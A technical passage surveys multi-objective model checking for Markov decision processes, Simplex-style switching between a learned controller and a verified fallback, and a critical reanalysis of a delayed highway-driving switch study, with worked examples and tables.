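- A numerical query finds the best value of one total reward subject to thresholds on the others. With a collision probability of at most 0.03, the lowest possible number of fallback uses is 0.206.
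- A Pareto query computes the whole Pareto curve, or an approximation of it. In the delay example, this is the entire line segment, because every reduction in collisions requires more fallback uses.

Forejt and colleagues require the bounds on total rewards without a step limit to be either all lower or all upper. Their method combines the rewards into a single sum, which must not mix positive and negative terms. Upper and lower bounds on probabilities can be mixed, because a small change to the model can turn an upper bound into a lower one.

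### The linear programme over expected visits

Etessami and colleagues answer achievability queries for probabilities with linear programming, and the same equations work for other total rewards. The unknowns are *v*(*s*, *a*), the expected visit counts for each choice in each state. For every state *s* that is not final, the system must leave as often as it arrives:

Σ *v*(*s*, *a*) = start(*s*) + Σ **P**(*s*′, *a*′, *s*) · *v*(*s*′, *a*′).

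The left sum runs over the choices *a* in *s*, and the right sum runs over all states *s*′ and choices *a*′. The term start(*s*) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. No count can be negative. Each requirement adds the constraint Σ ρᵢ(*s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is the threshold.

In the delay example, let *n* be the number of normal steps, *k* the number of delays at which the car keeps the learned controller, and *f* the number at which it uses the fallback. The equations are

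*n* = 1 + 0.7*n* + 0.90*k* + 0.99*f*

*k* + *f* = 0.1*n*.

The collision probability is 0.10*k* + 0.01*f*. Minimising *f* while keeping that probability at or below 0.03 gives *f* = 0.206, *k* = 0.279 and *n* = 4.85. The scheduler that achieves these values uses the fallback in the delayed state with probability *f*/(*k* + *f*) = 0.424, and it makes a new random choice at every delay.

Etessami and colleagues prove that this works whenever the targets are final states. If any scheduler meets the thresholds, the linear programme has a solution, and choosing actions in proportion to their visit counts in that solution gives a memoryless scheduler that also meets them. The scheduler therefore doesn't need memory if it can choose actions at random. If a target is not final, the state must include a flag that records whether the target has been visited. Before solving the programme, the method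 removes states from which no target is reachable, because a run could stay in them forever and make the visit counts infinite.

### Searching with weighted sums

Forejt and colleagues replace the linear programme with value iteration, which was up to about 150 times faster in their tests. Their algorithm tries one set of weights after another and collects the best point for each. For objectives with lower thresholds **r** = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₘ), it works as follows:

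1. Choose weights **w**, non-negative and adding up to 1, that give **r** a higher score than every point found so far. The score of a point **x** is **w**·**x** = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ.
2. Use value iteration on the combined reward Σ *w*ᵢρᵢ to find a scheduler with the highest score.
3. Compute each total reward separately under this scheduler. This gives a new point **q**.
4. If **q** scores lower than **r**, answer no.
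5. Otherwise, add **q** to the list. If some mixture of the listed points is at least as good as **r** in every objective, answer yes. If not, return to step 1.

In the three-action example with required probabilities of 0.2 for target 1 and 0.7 for target 2, the list starts empty, so any weights can be used first. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give *a*₃ the highest score, so the first point is also (0.5, 0.5). Its probability of 0.5 for target 2 is below the required 0.7.

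In the second iteration, the weights (0.2, 0.8) separate the requirement from this point, because the requirement scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.60 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50. Under these weights, *a*₁ scores 0.12, *a*₂ 0.64 and *a*₃ 0.50, so the algorithm picks *a*₂ and adds (0, 0.8) to the list. Since 0.64 is above 0.60, the requirement may still be achievable. The best mixture so far that reaches target 1 with probability 0.2 takes *a*₃ with probability 0.4 and *a*₂ with probability 0.6, but it reaches target 2 with probability 0.68, below the required 0.7.

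The third iteration shows that no scheduler can meet the requirement. With the weights (0.375, 0.625), both listed points score 0.50 and the requirement scores 0.5125, but no action or mixture of actions scores above 0.50. If the threshold for target 2 had been 0.65, the algorithm would have shown after the second iteration that the requirement was achievable.

If the answer is positive, the algorithm also returns a scheduler. At the start of the run, this scheduler randomly picks one of the schedulers the algorithm has found, then follows it throughout. The linear programme instead gives a scheduler that may choose randomly at every step. Two tools could therefore give the same answer for the delay example but return schedulers that distribute the risk differently.

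Setting weights by hand does not replace this search. Suppose an engineer assigns a penalty of 1 to each fallback use and *C* to a collision, then minimises the expected total penalty. If *C* is below 35/3, or about 11.7, the optimal scheduler always keeps the learned controller, and the collision probability is 4.8%. If *C* is higher, the optimal scheduler always uses the fallback, and the probability drops to 0.5%. At exactly 35/3, all schedulers have the same expected penalty, so no value of *C* singles out a scheduler within both limits.

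A numerical query uses the same loop, but raises the threshold on the chosen objective as it finds better points. A Pareto query compares the mixtures of known points with the region that the scores have not yet ruled out, and searches wherever the gap is too wide. In tests by Forejt and colleagues, approximating the curve took 2 to 11 points for two objectives, and 57 to 61 on a benchmark with three. The method also handles step limits, storing the best choices for each round of value iteration.

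### How hard the queries are

A Pareto curve can have far more corners than its model has states. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with *n* states and two objectives whose Pareto curves have at least *n*^(*c* log *n*) corners for some constant *c* > 0. This number grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so no algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time. An achievability query doesn't need to list them, because the linear programme describes the achievable set through visit counts, and the number of equations is proportional to the number of states.

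Computing an approximate curve is also feasible. The curve is a list of achievable points. For every achievable point, the list contains a point that is, in every objective, either better or within a factor of 1 + ε of it.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Achievability, fixed number of objectives | polynomial in the size of the model |
| Achievability, any number of objectives | PSPACE-hard; known algorithms take exponential time |
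| Exact Pareto curve | not possible in polynomial time, even for two objectives |
| Approximate Pareto curve for reaching final targets | polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε |
| Achievability by a memoryless deterministic scheduler | NP-complete, even for two objectives |

The last row may be surprising, since deterministic schedulers are simpler. Delgrange and colleagues prove it using the subset-sum problem, in which one has to pick numbers from a list of whole numbers so that they add up to a given total. For example, the list might be 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the required total 10. The four numbers add up to 25, so the corresponding MDP moves from its initial state to one of four states with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. In each of these states, the scheduler chooses between going left and going right, and it must go left with probability at least 10/25 overall and right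 with probability at least 15/25. A deterministic scheduler can do this only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 10, and none do. With randomisation the problem is easy, because the scheduler can go left with probability 0.4 in each of the four states.

Finding a suitable subset can be very hard when there are more numbers, and a fast general method for deterministic schedulers would solve every such case. Deterministic schedulers achieve only separate points, not the straight lines between them. Delgrange and colleagues search these points with mixed-integer linear programming, which combines yes-or-no decisions with continuous unknowns. Many of their test models had more than 10^10,000 memoryless deterministic schedulers, yet the method approximated Pareto curves for models with tens of thousands of states. For schedulers with limited memory, they add the memory to the state and apply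 the same method.

### The convex query

The standard queries are awkward when thresholds conflict. An achievability query only reports that the thresholds are out of reach, and a numerical query can relax just one of them. A Pareto query shows every option, but it becomes expensive as objectives are added and still leaves the choice to the engineer. Su and colleagues therefore introduce the convex query:

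minimise ℓ(**x**) over the achievable points **x** with **l** ≤ **x** ≤ **u**.

The hard bounds **l** and **u** must hold, and any of them can be infinite. The loss ℓ measures how undesirable a combination of totals is. It must be smooth and convex. Convexity means that the loss of a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of their losses. A typical loss is the squared distance from a list of soft thresholds, which the engineer would like to meet but can give up.

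The algorithm encloses the achievable set between two approximations and refines them only where this helps find the minimum. It starts with an arbitrary direction **w**.

1. Find the scheduler with the highest score in direction **w**, and compute its point **r**.
2. Add **r** to the list of found points. All mixtures of these points form the inner approximation, which contains only achievable points.
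3. Record that no achievable point scores above **r** in this direction. The points that satisfy all such conditions so far form the outer approximation, which contains the whole achievable set.
4. If no point of the outer approximation lies within the hard bounds, stop and report that the query is infeasible.
5. Find the outer point, which has the lowest loss in the outer approximation within the hard bounds. If the latest condition does not exclude the previous outer point, keep it.
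6. Find the inner point, which is the point of the inner approximation closest to the outer point.
7. If the inner point lies within the hard bounds and its loss exceeds that of the outer point by at most ε, return it.
8. Otherwise, let **w** point from the inner point to the outer point, scaled so that the sizes of its components add up to 1, and return to step 1.

The outer point may not be achievable, and the algorithm tests this by searching in the new direction. If a scheduler's point lies further out in that direction, it enlarges the inner approximation. Otherwise, the new condition excludes the outer point, and the algorithm has to look for another. Components of **w** can be negative, in which case the search favours lower values of the corresponding totals, so every total must be finite whether it is maximised or minimised.

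Suppose the three-action example has a hard lower bound of 0.6 on the probability of reaching target 2. The soft thresholds are 0.4 for target 1 and 0.7 for target 2, so the loss is (*x*₁ − 0.4)² + (*x*₂ − 0.7)².

| Round | Direction | New point | Outer point | Inner point | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.5, 0.5) | inner point breaks the hard bound |
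| 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.8) | (0.35, 0.65) | (0.324, 0.606) | 0.0097 |
| 3 | (0.375, 0.625) | (0, 0.8) again | (0.333, 0.6) | (0.333, 0.6) | 0 |

After the first round, the only bound is that the two probabilities add up to at most 1. The point within this bound closest to the soft thresholds, called the outer point, is (0.35, 0.65), and the next direction leads from (0.5, 0.5) towards it. The second round finds *a*₂, whose mixtures with *a*₃ come close to the outer point but do not reach it. In the third round, no action scores above 0.5, while the outer point scores 0.5375, so the algorithm discards that point. The new outer point lies on the line between *a*₂ and *a*₃, so it is achievable and the search ends.

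The inner point from the second round was within 0.0003 of the lowest possible loss. With a small ε, the algorithm still had to continue because it had not yet ruled out the better outer point.

### What the theorem guarantees and which scheduler comes out

Su and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates. It reports that the query is infeasible exactly when no achievable point satisfies the hard bounds. Otherwise, it returns an achievable point that satisfies them and has a loss within ε of the minimum. The algorithm terminates because every round either finds a point on a new face of the polytope, which has finitely many faces, or adds a condition along a face. It can add only finitely many conditions along any one face, because each new direction must be at least 90 degrees from the earlier ones, and a space with *m* dimensions has room for at most 2*m* such directions.

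The proof assumes exact results in every round, but value iteration returns approximations, so a point very close to a hard bound may lie slightly on the wrong side of it. Su and colleagues' tool, MOPMC, also stops after 200 rounds. If the stopping rule does not hold by then, the theorem does not cover the tool's result.

The algorithm returns a point, so an engineer still has to derive a scheduler from it. The inner point is a mixture *p*₁**r**₁ + … + *p*ₙ**r**ₙ of points found by the search, each of which comes from a known scheduler. Su and colleagues recommend selecting one of these schedulers at random with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. In the three-action example, this means choosing *a*₃ with probability 2/3 and *a*₂ with probability 1/3. For *m* objectives, at most *m* + 1 of the probabilities need to be nonzero.

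The scheduler has to be selected once per run. Su and colleagues also write the result as a weighted sum of schedulers, which a programmer could easily misread as an instruction to apply the probabilities afresh in every state. In the delay example, suppose the hard bound on the collision probability is 0.0265 and the query returns equal weights for the two deterministic schedulers. Tossing a fair coin once per trip to choose between them gives a collision probability of 0.0263, which satisfies the bound, but tossing it at every delay gives 0.0268, which breaks it. An engineer who prefers a toss at every delay can get the same totals as one toss per trip by averaging the visit counts of the schedulers and taking the proportions from those, as in the linear programme. This gives the 51.1% coin.

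### Choosing the loss

An unweighted squared-error loss depends on the units of each objective. Suppose the soft thresholds in the delay example are a collision probability of 1% and 0.1 fallback uses per trip, and no scheduler can meet both. If the engineer writes the collision probability as a number between 0 and 1, an error of one percentage point adds 0.0001 to the loss, but if they write it as a percentage, the same error adds 1. The units for fallback uses don't change, so the best scheduler is very different in the two cases.

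| Unit for collisions | Unit for fallback uses | Best collision probability | Best fallback uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability | uses per trip | 3.9% | 0.10 |
| percentage points | uses per trip | 1.0% | 0.43 |
| percentage points | tenths of a use per trip | 2.7% | 0.24 |

Su and colleagues use the unweighted mean squared error, but note that a weighted version would also work. Choosing weights is the same as choosing units. In the last row, an excess of one percentage point in collisions counts as much as an excess of 0.1 fallback uses. Whether that exchange is reasonable is a judgement about safety and comfort that cannot be derived from the model. A hard bound does not have this problem, because a limit of 3% is the same as a limit of 0.03.

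Squared error also penalises results that are better than the soft thresholds. In the three-action example, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, the query returns a coin toss between *a*₁ and *a*₂, which meets both thresholds exactly and so has zero loss. Action *a*₃ has a higher loss, even though it reaches each target with probability 0.5, which is above both thresholds. One remedy is to set each threshold to the best value that its objective can reach alone, here 0.6 and 0.8. No achievable point exceeds these values in any objective, so the closest one lies on the Pareto curve when there are no hard bounds. The query then returns probabilities of 0.44 and 0.54, from a scheduler that takes *a*₃ in 88% of runs and *a*₂ in the rest.

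## Modelling the switch between a learned controller and a fallback

The designer in the delay example only had to decide whether to use the fallback when data arrive late. A real switch also needs rules for when the fallback takes over, which fallback to use and when to return control to the network. Most such switches follow the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to upgrade control systems while they were running. Recent proposals such as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still centre on it.

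### Simplex and shields

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp et al., 2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system: an advanced controller, here the learned one, that performs well but has no guarantee; a baseline controller, here the fallback, that engineers have verified; and switching logic that selects which one acts. Verifying the fallback yields a recoverable region, a set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe indefinitely. If the learned controller's next action could take the system out of this region, the fallback takes over.

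*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover that must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. Its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², so the rover needs *v*²/3.2 metres to stop from speed *v*, or 0.2 metres at its top speed of 0.8 m/s. With the required clearance and another 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors, the recoverable region at top speed starts 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds, the switching logic simulates one step with the network's command and calls the fallback if the rover would end up outside the region.

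The safety proof is a short induction. The rover starts inside the region. At each step, either the network's action keeps it there or the fallback acts, and the fallback keeps it there by definition. The proof holds for any network, provided that the fallback's region is correct, the simulation matches the real rover, and the switching logic has the rover's true state.

A shield also overrides unsafe actions, but it corrects them one at a time and leaves the learned controller in charge. If the network outputs too sharp a turn, a shield might substitute a gentler one, while a Simplex architecture would switch control to another controller, possibly for many steps.

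Correcting actions during training can leave a network dependent on the correction. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable action before it took effect. When they tested these networks without the correction, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action. Networks trained with a penalty for such actions, instead of the correction, produced none in 1,000 runs.

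### When to switch

Switching to the fallback only when a lookahead predicts that the learned controller is about to cause an accident can be too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state example. The learned controller moves the system from a safe start to a middle state, from which both controllers crash. The lookahead allows this move because the middle state is not yet an accident. Looking further ahead does not help in general, because a crash can become unavoidable more steps in advance than the lookahead covers.

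Switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe but can be more restrictive than necessary. In a variant of the example, the fallback still crashes from the middle state, but the learned controller returns to the start. The recoverable region then contains only the start, so the switch never lets the learned controller act, although it could have run safely forever.

Miller and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the switch as an optimisation problem. Each step earns a non-negative reward, for example 1 for using the learned controller, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ. They replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty of

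*r*max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where *r*max is the largest reward and *n* is the number of states. They prove that if any safe switching rule exists, every memoryless deterministic rule that is optimal under these new rewards is safe, and earns the most original reward of all safe rules.

With γ = 0.995, a maximum reward of 1 and 10,000 states, the penalty is about 10²⁴. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states, *n*, with the length of the longest episode, 150 or 400 steps, which gives penalties of about 420 and 1,500. The neural network they trained to make the switching decisions caused no safety violations in the scenarios they tested, and it often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the standard methods did. But the theorem covers an exact optimum, which training only approximates, and in two scenarios the trained switch used the untrusted controller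 less than a standard method did.

The theorem also extends to MDPs, but there "safe" means that an accident has probability zero. In the delay example, both controllers can crash after a delay, so no safe rule exists and the theorem does not help choose between them.

### Which fallback, and for how long

A fallback has to be simple enough to verify and strong enough to recover the system. For an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues use a fallback that turns the insulin pump off. This cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the switch has to happen before the dose is too high. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. They prove that runtime checks can replace this verification, so the fallback can also be a neural network.

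Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small recoverable region and enlarge it during operation. When the learned controller proposes an action that leads outside the region, their program first tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the new state. If that fails, it looks for a sequence of commands that leads back into the region and repairs the fallback by adding the sequence. In their simplest example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the region starts as −1 to 2. A new proof raises the region's upper limit to 4, and two repairs raise it to 8. They prove that extensions and repairs both keep the region safe, meaning that it contains no bad state and the fallback never leaves it.

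The guarantee holds for any learned controller but only for the modelled system. In Maderbacher and colleagues' racing example, the car is a point that changes speed instantly and has 36 possible headings. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, an extension took less than a second, and a switching check took about 10 milliseconds. Repairs were much slower. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 hours on another, so they recommend doing the repairs in a simulator before deployment.

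In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues return control automatically. Their rover's network gets control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. If it got control back at the boundary where the fallback took over, the two controllers might alternate at every step. While the fallback drives, the system retrains the network. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the original and retrained networks from 1,000 starting positions, without the switch. After retraining, runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

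The last decision is whether these settings stay fixed. Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't require randomness because it covers maximising a single reward under an absolute safety condition. When there are limits on several totals, choosing between settings at random can satisfy them all even if no fixed setting does, as in the three-action example. Su and colleagues therefore allow a configuration to be fixed, drawn at random or changed during a drive.

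### A timed automaton for late observations

The triggers above depend on the system's current state, which is unavailable to the switching logic when an observation is late. Su and colleagues instead use a timeout, switching to a fallback if no observation has arrived after *t* seconds. Their fallbacks are simple rule-based controllers without a proven recoverable region, so the paper's safety measures are total rewards, such as the share of steps with a short headway (the gap to the car ahead).

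They describe the switch as a timed automaton, a finite graph of states with clocks. All clocks advance at the same rate as real time, and a transition can reset some of them to zero. A transition may also have a guard, a condition on clocks or true-or-false variables that must hold before the system can take it. A state can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays there, which can force it to leave in time. The basic switch has a single clock, *z*, and works as follows:

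1. Choose a configuration, made up of a threshold *t* and a fallback.
2. Wait for an observation. If it arrives while *z* < *t*, the learned controller acts and control passes to step 4. If *z* reaches *t* first, the fallback takes over.
3. The fallback waits for the observation and acts. If a condition φ holds, for example on the state of the road, it gives up control. Otherwise it repeats this step.
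4. Reset *z* to zero and return to step 1.

Su and colleagues require every state with several transitions to be one of two types. In a branching state, the guards are mutually exclusive, so the running system determines which transition is taken. Steps 2 and 3 contain branching states, because an observation is either in time or late, and φ is either true or false. In a choice state, all guards are equivalent, so the designer has to decide which transition to take. The basic switch has one choice state, in step 1. Any timed automaton can be rewritten to meet this requirement, and doing so prevents the mistake of letting the designer choose how late the data are.

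### From automaton to MDP

The conversion keeps the automaton's states and removes its clocks. In a choice state or a state with a single transition, each transition becomes a choice that leads to its next state with probability 1. In a branching state, the conversion creates one unlabelled choice and replaces each guard with the probability that it holds. This choice leads at random to one of several new intermediate states, each of which continues with the original transition.

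Su and colleagues model the timeout by assuming roughly exponential delays with a mean of 0.2 seconds. The fallback therefore takes over with probability e^(−0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.61 when the threshold is 0.1 seconds and e^(−0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.37 when it is 0.2 seconds. These probabilities are high for a fault that is supposed to be rare, so the model represents a badly delayed system rather than an ordinary drive.

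With two thresholds and two fallbacks there are four configurations. The lines below, adapted from the published PRISM model with these probabilities filled in, cover the two that use fallback 1:

```
// choice state: the designer picks a configuration
[conf] sm=0 -> (sm'=1) & (conf'=1);   // threshold 0.1 s
[conf] sm=0 -> (sm'=1) & (conf'=3);   // threshold 0.2 s

// branching state: is the observation in time?
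[] sm=1 & sp=0 & ss=0 & conf=1 -> 0.39:(sp'=1) + 0.61:(ss'=1);
[] sm=1 & sp=0 & ss=0 & conf=3 -> 0.63:(sp'=1) + 0.37:(ss'=1);

// branching state: may the fallback give up control?
[] ss=3 & conf=1 -> (1-p1ex):(ss'=4) + p1ex:(ss'=5);
```

Setting `sp` to 1 starts the learned controller's path, and setting `ss` to 1 starts the fallback's. The parameter `p1ex` is the probability that φ holds. Separate modules count the steps, record the driving measures and keep the fallback active for a minimum period. Transitions with the same label in different modules happen together.

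The minimum stay has a large effect. The model sets it to 4, but the counter increases only when the fallback acts again, so the fallback acts at least five times before it can give up control. Over a drive of 40 steps, the fallback therefore controls on average at least 88% of steps with the 0.1-second threshold and at least 73% with the 0.2-second threshold, even if φ always holds.

An engineer who reuses the model should check two details. In the shorter of the two published listings, a comment labels the first trigger probability as the chance of entering the learned controller's path, but the rule uses it for the fallback's path. Following the comment would swap 0.61 with 0.39 and 0.37 with 0.63, so the shorter threshold would trigger the fallback less often than the longer one. In the full listing, once the minimum stay is over and φ holds, the rules for giving up control and for continuing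 are both enabled. The scheduler can then keep the fallback in control, although in the automaton φ determines whether it stays. Allowing the rule for continuing only before the minimum stay is over would remove this choice.

### What happens to the clocks

Su and colleagues use timed automata for the design because an MDP has no clocks to express a timeout, and because the designer can fill in an MDP's probabilities only after separating branching states from choice states. They then convert the automata to an MDP so that they can analyse the design with multi-objective model checking. They call this conversion ad hoc and point out that it differs from the standard meaning of a timed automaton, in which a state includes the exact value of every clock.

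The probabilistic timed automaton, a timed automaton with random transitions, is an established alternative. Sproston's *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (2026) proves that grouping clock values into finitely many regions produces an MDP that gives correct answers for several probability thresholds at once, although this MDP can be exponentially larger than the automaton. For expected rewards, *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) recommends digital clocks, which advance in whole units and also produce a finite MDP.

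Neither method would give the 0.61 directly. In a probabilistic timed automaton, the scheduler chooses how long to wait, so all or none of the observations could be late, depending on the scheduler. To use a measured delay distribution, an engineer has to add it as random transitions, and Su and colleagues' conversion is a short way to do this.

For the basic timeout, the conversion is exact if delays are independent and identically distributed. The switch compares the clock with the threshold once and resets the clock before the next wait, so a random draw with probability 0.61 has the same effect as running the clock. *Model Checking Probabilistic Timed Automata with One or Two Clocks* (2008) describes a similar class of simple systems, in which the timing of a transition depends only on the time since the last one.

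The result can be wrong if the automaton tests a clock twice without resetting it. Suppose the car slows down after 0.1 seconds without data and hands over to the fallback after 0.2 seconds, and that waits exceed these limits with probabilities 0.61 and 0.37. The probability of a handover is then 0.37. Two independent draws would give 0.22, because they ignore that every wait longer than 0.2 seconds has already exceeded 0.1. The second draw should use the probability of exceeding 0.2 seconds given that 0.1 have passed, which is 0.37/0.61, or 0.61. The definition of the conversion allows conditional probabilities, but the engineer has to notice when they are needed.

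The MDP does not record how late an observation was. With a threshold of 0.1 seconds, about 14% of the observations that trigger the fallback take longer than 0.5 seconds. The fallback may handle these much worse than observations that take 0.11 seconds, but the model treats them alike. Splitting late observations into two or three classes, with separate simulation estimates for each, would fix this.

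### A car without a memory of the road

The driving measures raise a more serious problem than the clocks. The published model draws new values for headway and time to collision at every step, as it does for lane status. The probabilities depend only on the configuration, not on the previous headway or the controller that has just acted.

If the configuration stays fixed, each of the 40 steps adds *p*/40 to the total for short headways, where *p* is the estimated probability for that configuration. The total is *p*, so model checking returns the estimate from simulation. Changing the trigger probability from 0.61 to 0.37 in the model would alter the controller cost but not the headway, time to collision or lane departures. To find out how a new threshold affects headway, an engineer has to run new simulations.

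Choosing the configuration at random once per drive also causes no problem, because it only averages these totals. But if the configuration changes during a drive, the model has to combine probabilities that may not apply. Suppose headways are short in 30% of steps under configuration A and 5% under B, and a car spends half its steps in each, so the model predicts 17.5%. If the car switches between the two every few steps, it may still have the long headway from B when it enters A, and the real figure could be well below 17.5%. But if B needs a long time to open a gap, the real figure could be well above 17.5%.

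The most natural way to adapt a switch is to use a more cautious fallback when the car ahead is close. The model cannot represent this because it resets the headway record before the next configuration choice. A scheduler can therefore vary the configuration with the number of steps taken, but not with the traffic.

Su and colleagues list the Markov assumption as a threat to the validity of their results and refer to their test in which probabilities were changed by up to 15%. That test changes the probabilities but not the structure of the model, so it would not reveal an error caused by leaving the previous headway out of the state. Keeping the last value of each measure in the state and using separate probabilities for each controller would address much of the problem. This would increase the number of probabilities for driving measures from 12 to 48, and some of them would describe rare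 situations that need many more simulated drives to estimate.

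## Comparing switch designs for a highway-driving agent

Su and colleagues tested their switch in HighwayEnv, a simulator of motorway traffic. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the agent in the standard task earns reward for driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the right. A standard drive lasts 40 seconds with one decision per second, which matches the 40 steps of the switch model.

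Su and colleagues trained the learned controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. Training involved no delays because the standard simulator pauses while the agent decides. For the tests, they changed the simulator so that traffic keeps moving between the agent's observation and its action. This delay was either constant or random with a given average.

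The switch designs were compared on time to collision, headway, lane departure and the cost of the controllers in use. Collisions were not among the measures, although they would be easy to count because the Farama Foundation's source code ends a standard drive as soon as the car crashes. A drive that ends early also contributes fewer steps to the other measures, so a controller that crashes often could look better than it is.

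### The effect of delay without a switch

The table shows how the learned controller drove alone with a fixed delay. One step in ten had a time to collision at or below the value in the second column.

| Fixed delay | 10th percentile of time to collision | Median headway | Steps off the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.0 s | 4.84 s | 0.01% |
| 0.10 s | 25.0 s | 4.09 s | 0.01% |
| 0.15 s | 20.7 s | 4.21 s | 3.28% |
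| 0.20 s | 16.9 s | 4.63 s | 23.16% |
| 0.30 s | 11.7 s | 4.74 s | 54.16% |
| 0.40 s | 8.7 s | 4.70 s | 63.24% |
| 0.50 s | 9.3 s | 5.03 s | 63.08% |

Lane keeping fails abruptly as the delay increases. The car is almost never out of its lane at a delay of 0.1 seconds, but it is out of its lane for nearly a quarter of all steps at 0.2 seconds. Time to collision falls more gradually, and headway hardly changes.

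Random delays affect the car differently from fixed ones. With an average delay of 0.05 seconds, the 10th percentile of time to collision drops to 18.9 seconds, compared with 27.8 for a fixed delay of the same length, probably because of occasional long delays. With an average of 0.2 seconds, however, the car is off its lane for 11.52% of steps, half the figure for the fixed delay. If the delays are roughly exponential, 63% of them are shorter than the average, and in the table lane keeping improves sharply just below 0.2 seconds.

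The switch analysis uses random delays averaging 0.2 seconds. Without a switch, the 10th percentile of time to collision is 14.46 seconds and the median headway is 3.97 seconds. Su and colleagues use these two values as cut-offs and compute the percentile rank of each, which is the share of steps at or below it. Without a switch, the ranks are 10% and 50% by definition, and a good design should lower them.

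Neither cut-off marks an emergency. Drivers are often taught to keep a gap of two seconds, about half the cut-off for a short headway here. The two ranks therefore measure how closely the car follows traffic, and a design could improve both without preventing any near misses.

### Four configurations

The four configurations, C1 to C4, combine two fallbacks with two delay thresholds. For each one, the model needs five probabilities: that the fallback takes over, that it is allowed to hand back control, that headway is short, that time to collision is low, and that the car is in its lane. Su and colleagues calculated the four takeover probabilities from their assumed delay distribution and estimated the other 16 by simulation.

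They report each design's results as differences from the lowest value that any scheduler achieves. Adding these back gives the totals below.

| Design | Controller cost | Low time to collision | Short headway | Off the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: fallback 1 after 0.1 s | 1.8485 | 6.77% | 31.59% | 16.43% |
| C2: fallback 2 after 0.1 s | 1.9328 | 3.10% | 18.57% | 17.50% |
| C3: fallback 1 after 0.2 s | 1.8893 | 6.63% | 31.32% | 16.39% |
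| C4: fallback 2 after 0.2 s | 1.9336 | 3.08% | 19.06% | 17.50% |
| Equal mix of C1 to C4 | 1.9116 | 4.81% | 24.76% | 16.98% |
| Convex query | 1.9000 | 4.00% | 21.89% | 17.23% |
| Lowest value for each measure | 1.8485 | 3.08% | 18.39% | 16.39% |

The choice of fallback matters much more than the threshold. Compared with fallback 1, fallback 2 halves the share of steps with a low time to collision and reduces short headways by about two fifths, but the car spends about one percentage point more of its steps off the lane. Doubling the threshold changes no driving measure by more than half a percentage point.

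The cost column also shows how often each controller drives. Each step costs 1 with the learned controller and 2 with a fallback, and the total is averaged over the drive, so a cost of 1.8485 means the fallback acts in 84.85% of steps. This share ranges from about 85% to 93% across the four configurations, even though the switch was meant for rare delays. The study therefore mostly compares a delayed network with rule-based driving.

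An always-on fallback is therefore an obvious design to compare, but the study doesn't include one. If one drove about as well as C2, the switch would add little at this level of delay.

### Inconsistencies in the published figures

C3 has a higher cost than C1, although it waits longer before calling the same fallback. C1's fallback share of 85% is also below the published model's minimum of 88%.

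Both problems would largely disappear if the analysis had used the complement of each takeover probability (0.39 instead of 0.61 for C1, and 0.63 instead of 0.37 for C3). An engineer who followed the comment in the shorter listing would enter these values. The minimum share would then be about 76% for C1 and 89% for C3, compared with the reported 85% and 89%. The driving measures would not change.

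The lowest headway figure, 18.39%, is also below the figures for all four configurations, although Su and colleagues write that one of the four always attains the best value of each measure. In the published model, every step adds one of four fixed headway probabilities, so no scheduler should achieve a lower figure than the best configuration. The difference is only 0.18 percentage points, but it means that the listing and the table do not describe exactly the same model.

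The paper's text and table also differ in smaller ways. C1 has the fewest lane departures in the text, but C3 has the fewest in the table. For the convex query, time to collision is low in 3.77% of steps in the text and 4.00% in the table, while lane departure occurs in 17.20% of steps in the text and 17.23% in the table.

PRISM, Storm and MOPMC gave the same results for every query they all support. This makes a solver error unlikely, but a wrong probability in the model would affect the results of all three.

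### Checking the achievability queries by hand

Su and colleagues ran two achievability queries, each limiting all four measures. In the tools' results, some scheduler meets the looser limits and none meets the stricter ones. Readers can check both answers with mixtures that pick one configuration at the start of each drive, because a mixture's totals are weighted averages of the rows above.

A mixture of 20% C1 and 80% C2 meets the looser limits.

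| Measure | Looser limit | 20% C1, 80% C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller cost | 2.0 | 1.916 |
| Low time to collision | 4.0% | 3.83% |
| Short headway | 23% | 21.2% |
| Off the lane | 17.4% | 17.29% |

No single configuration meets the requirements. C1 and C3 have a low time to collision too often, and C2 and C4 leave the lane too often. The same effect appeared in the three-action example, where only a random choice met both requirements. The cost limit does not affect this result, because the cost would be exactly 2 even if the fallback drove all the time.

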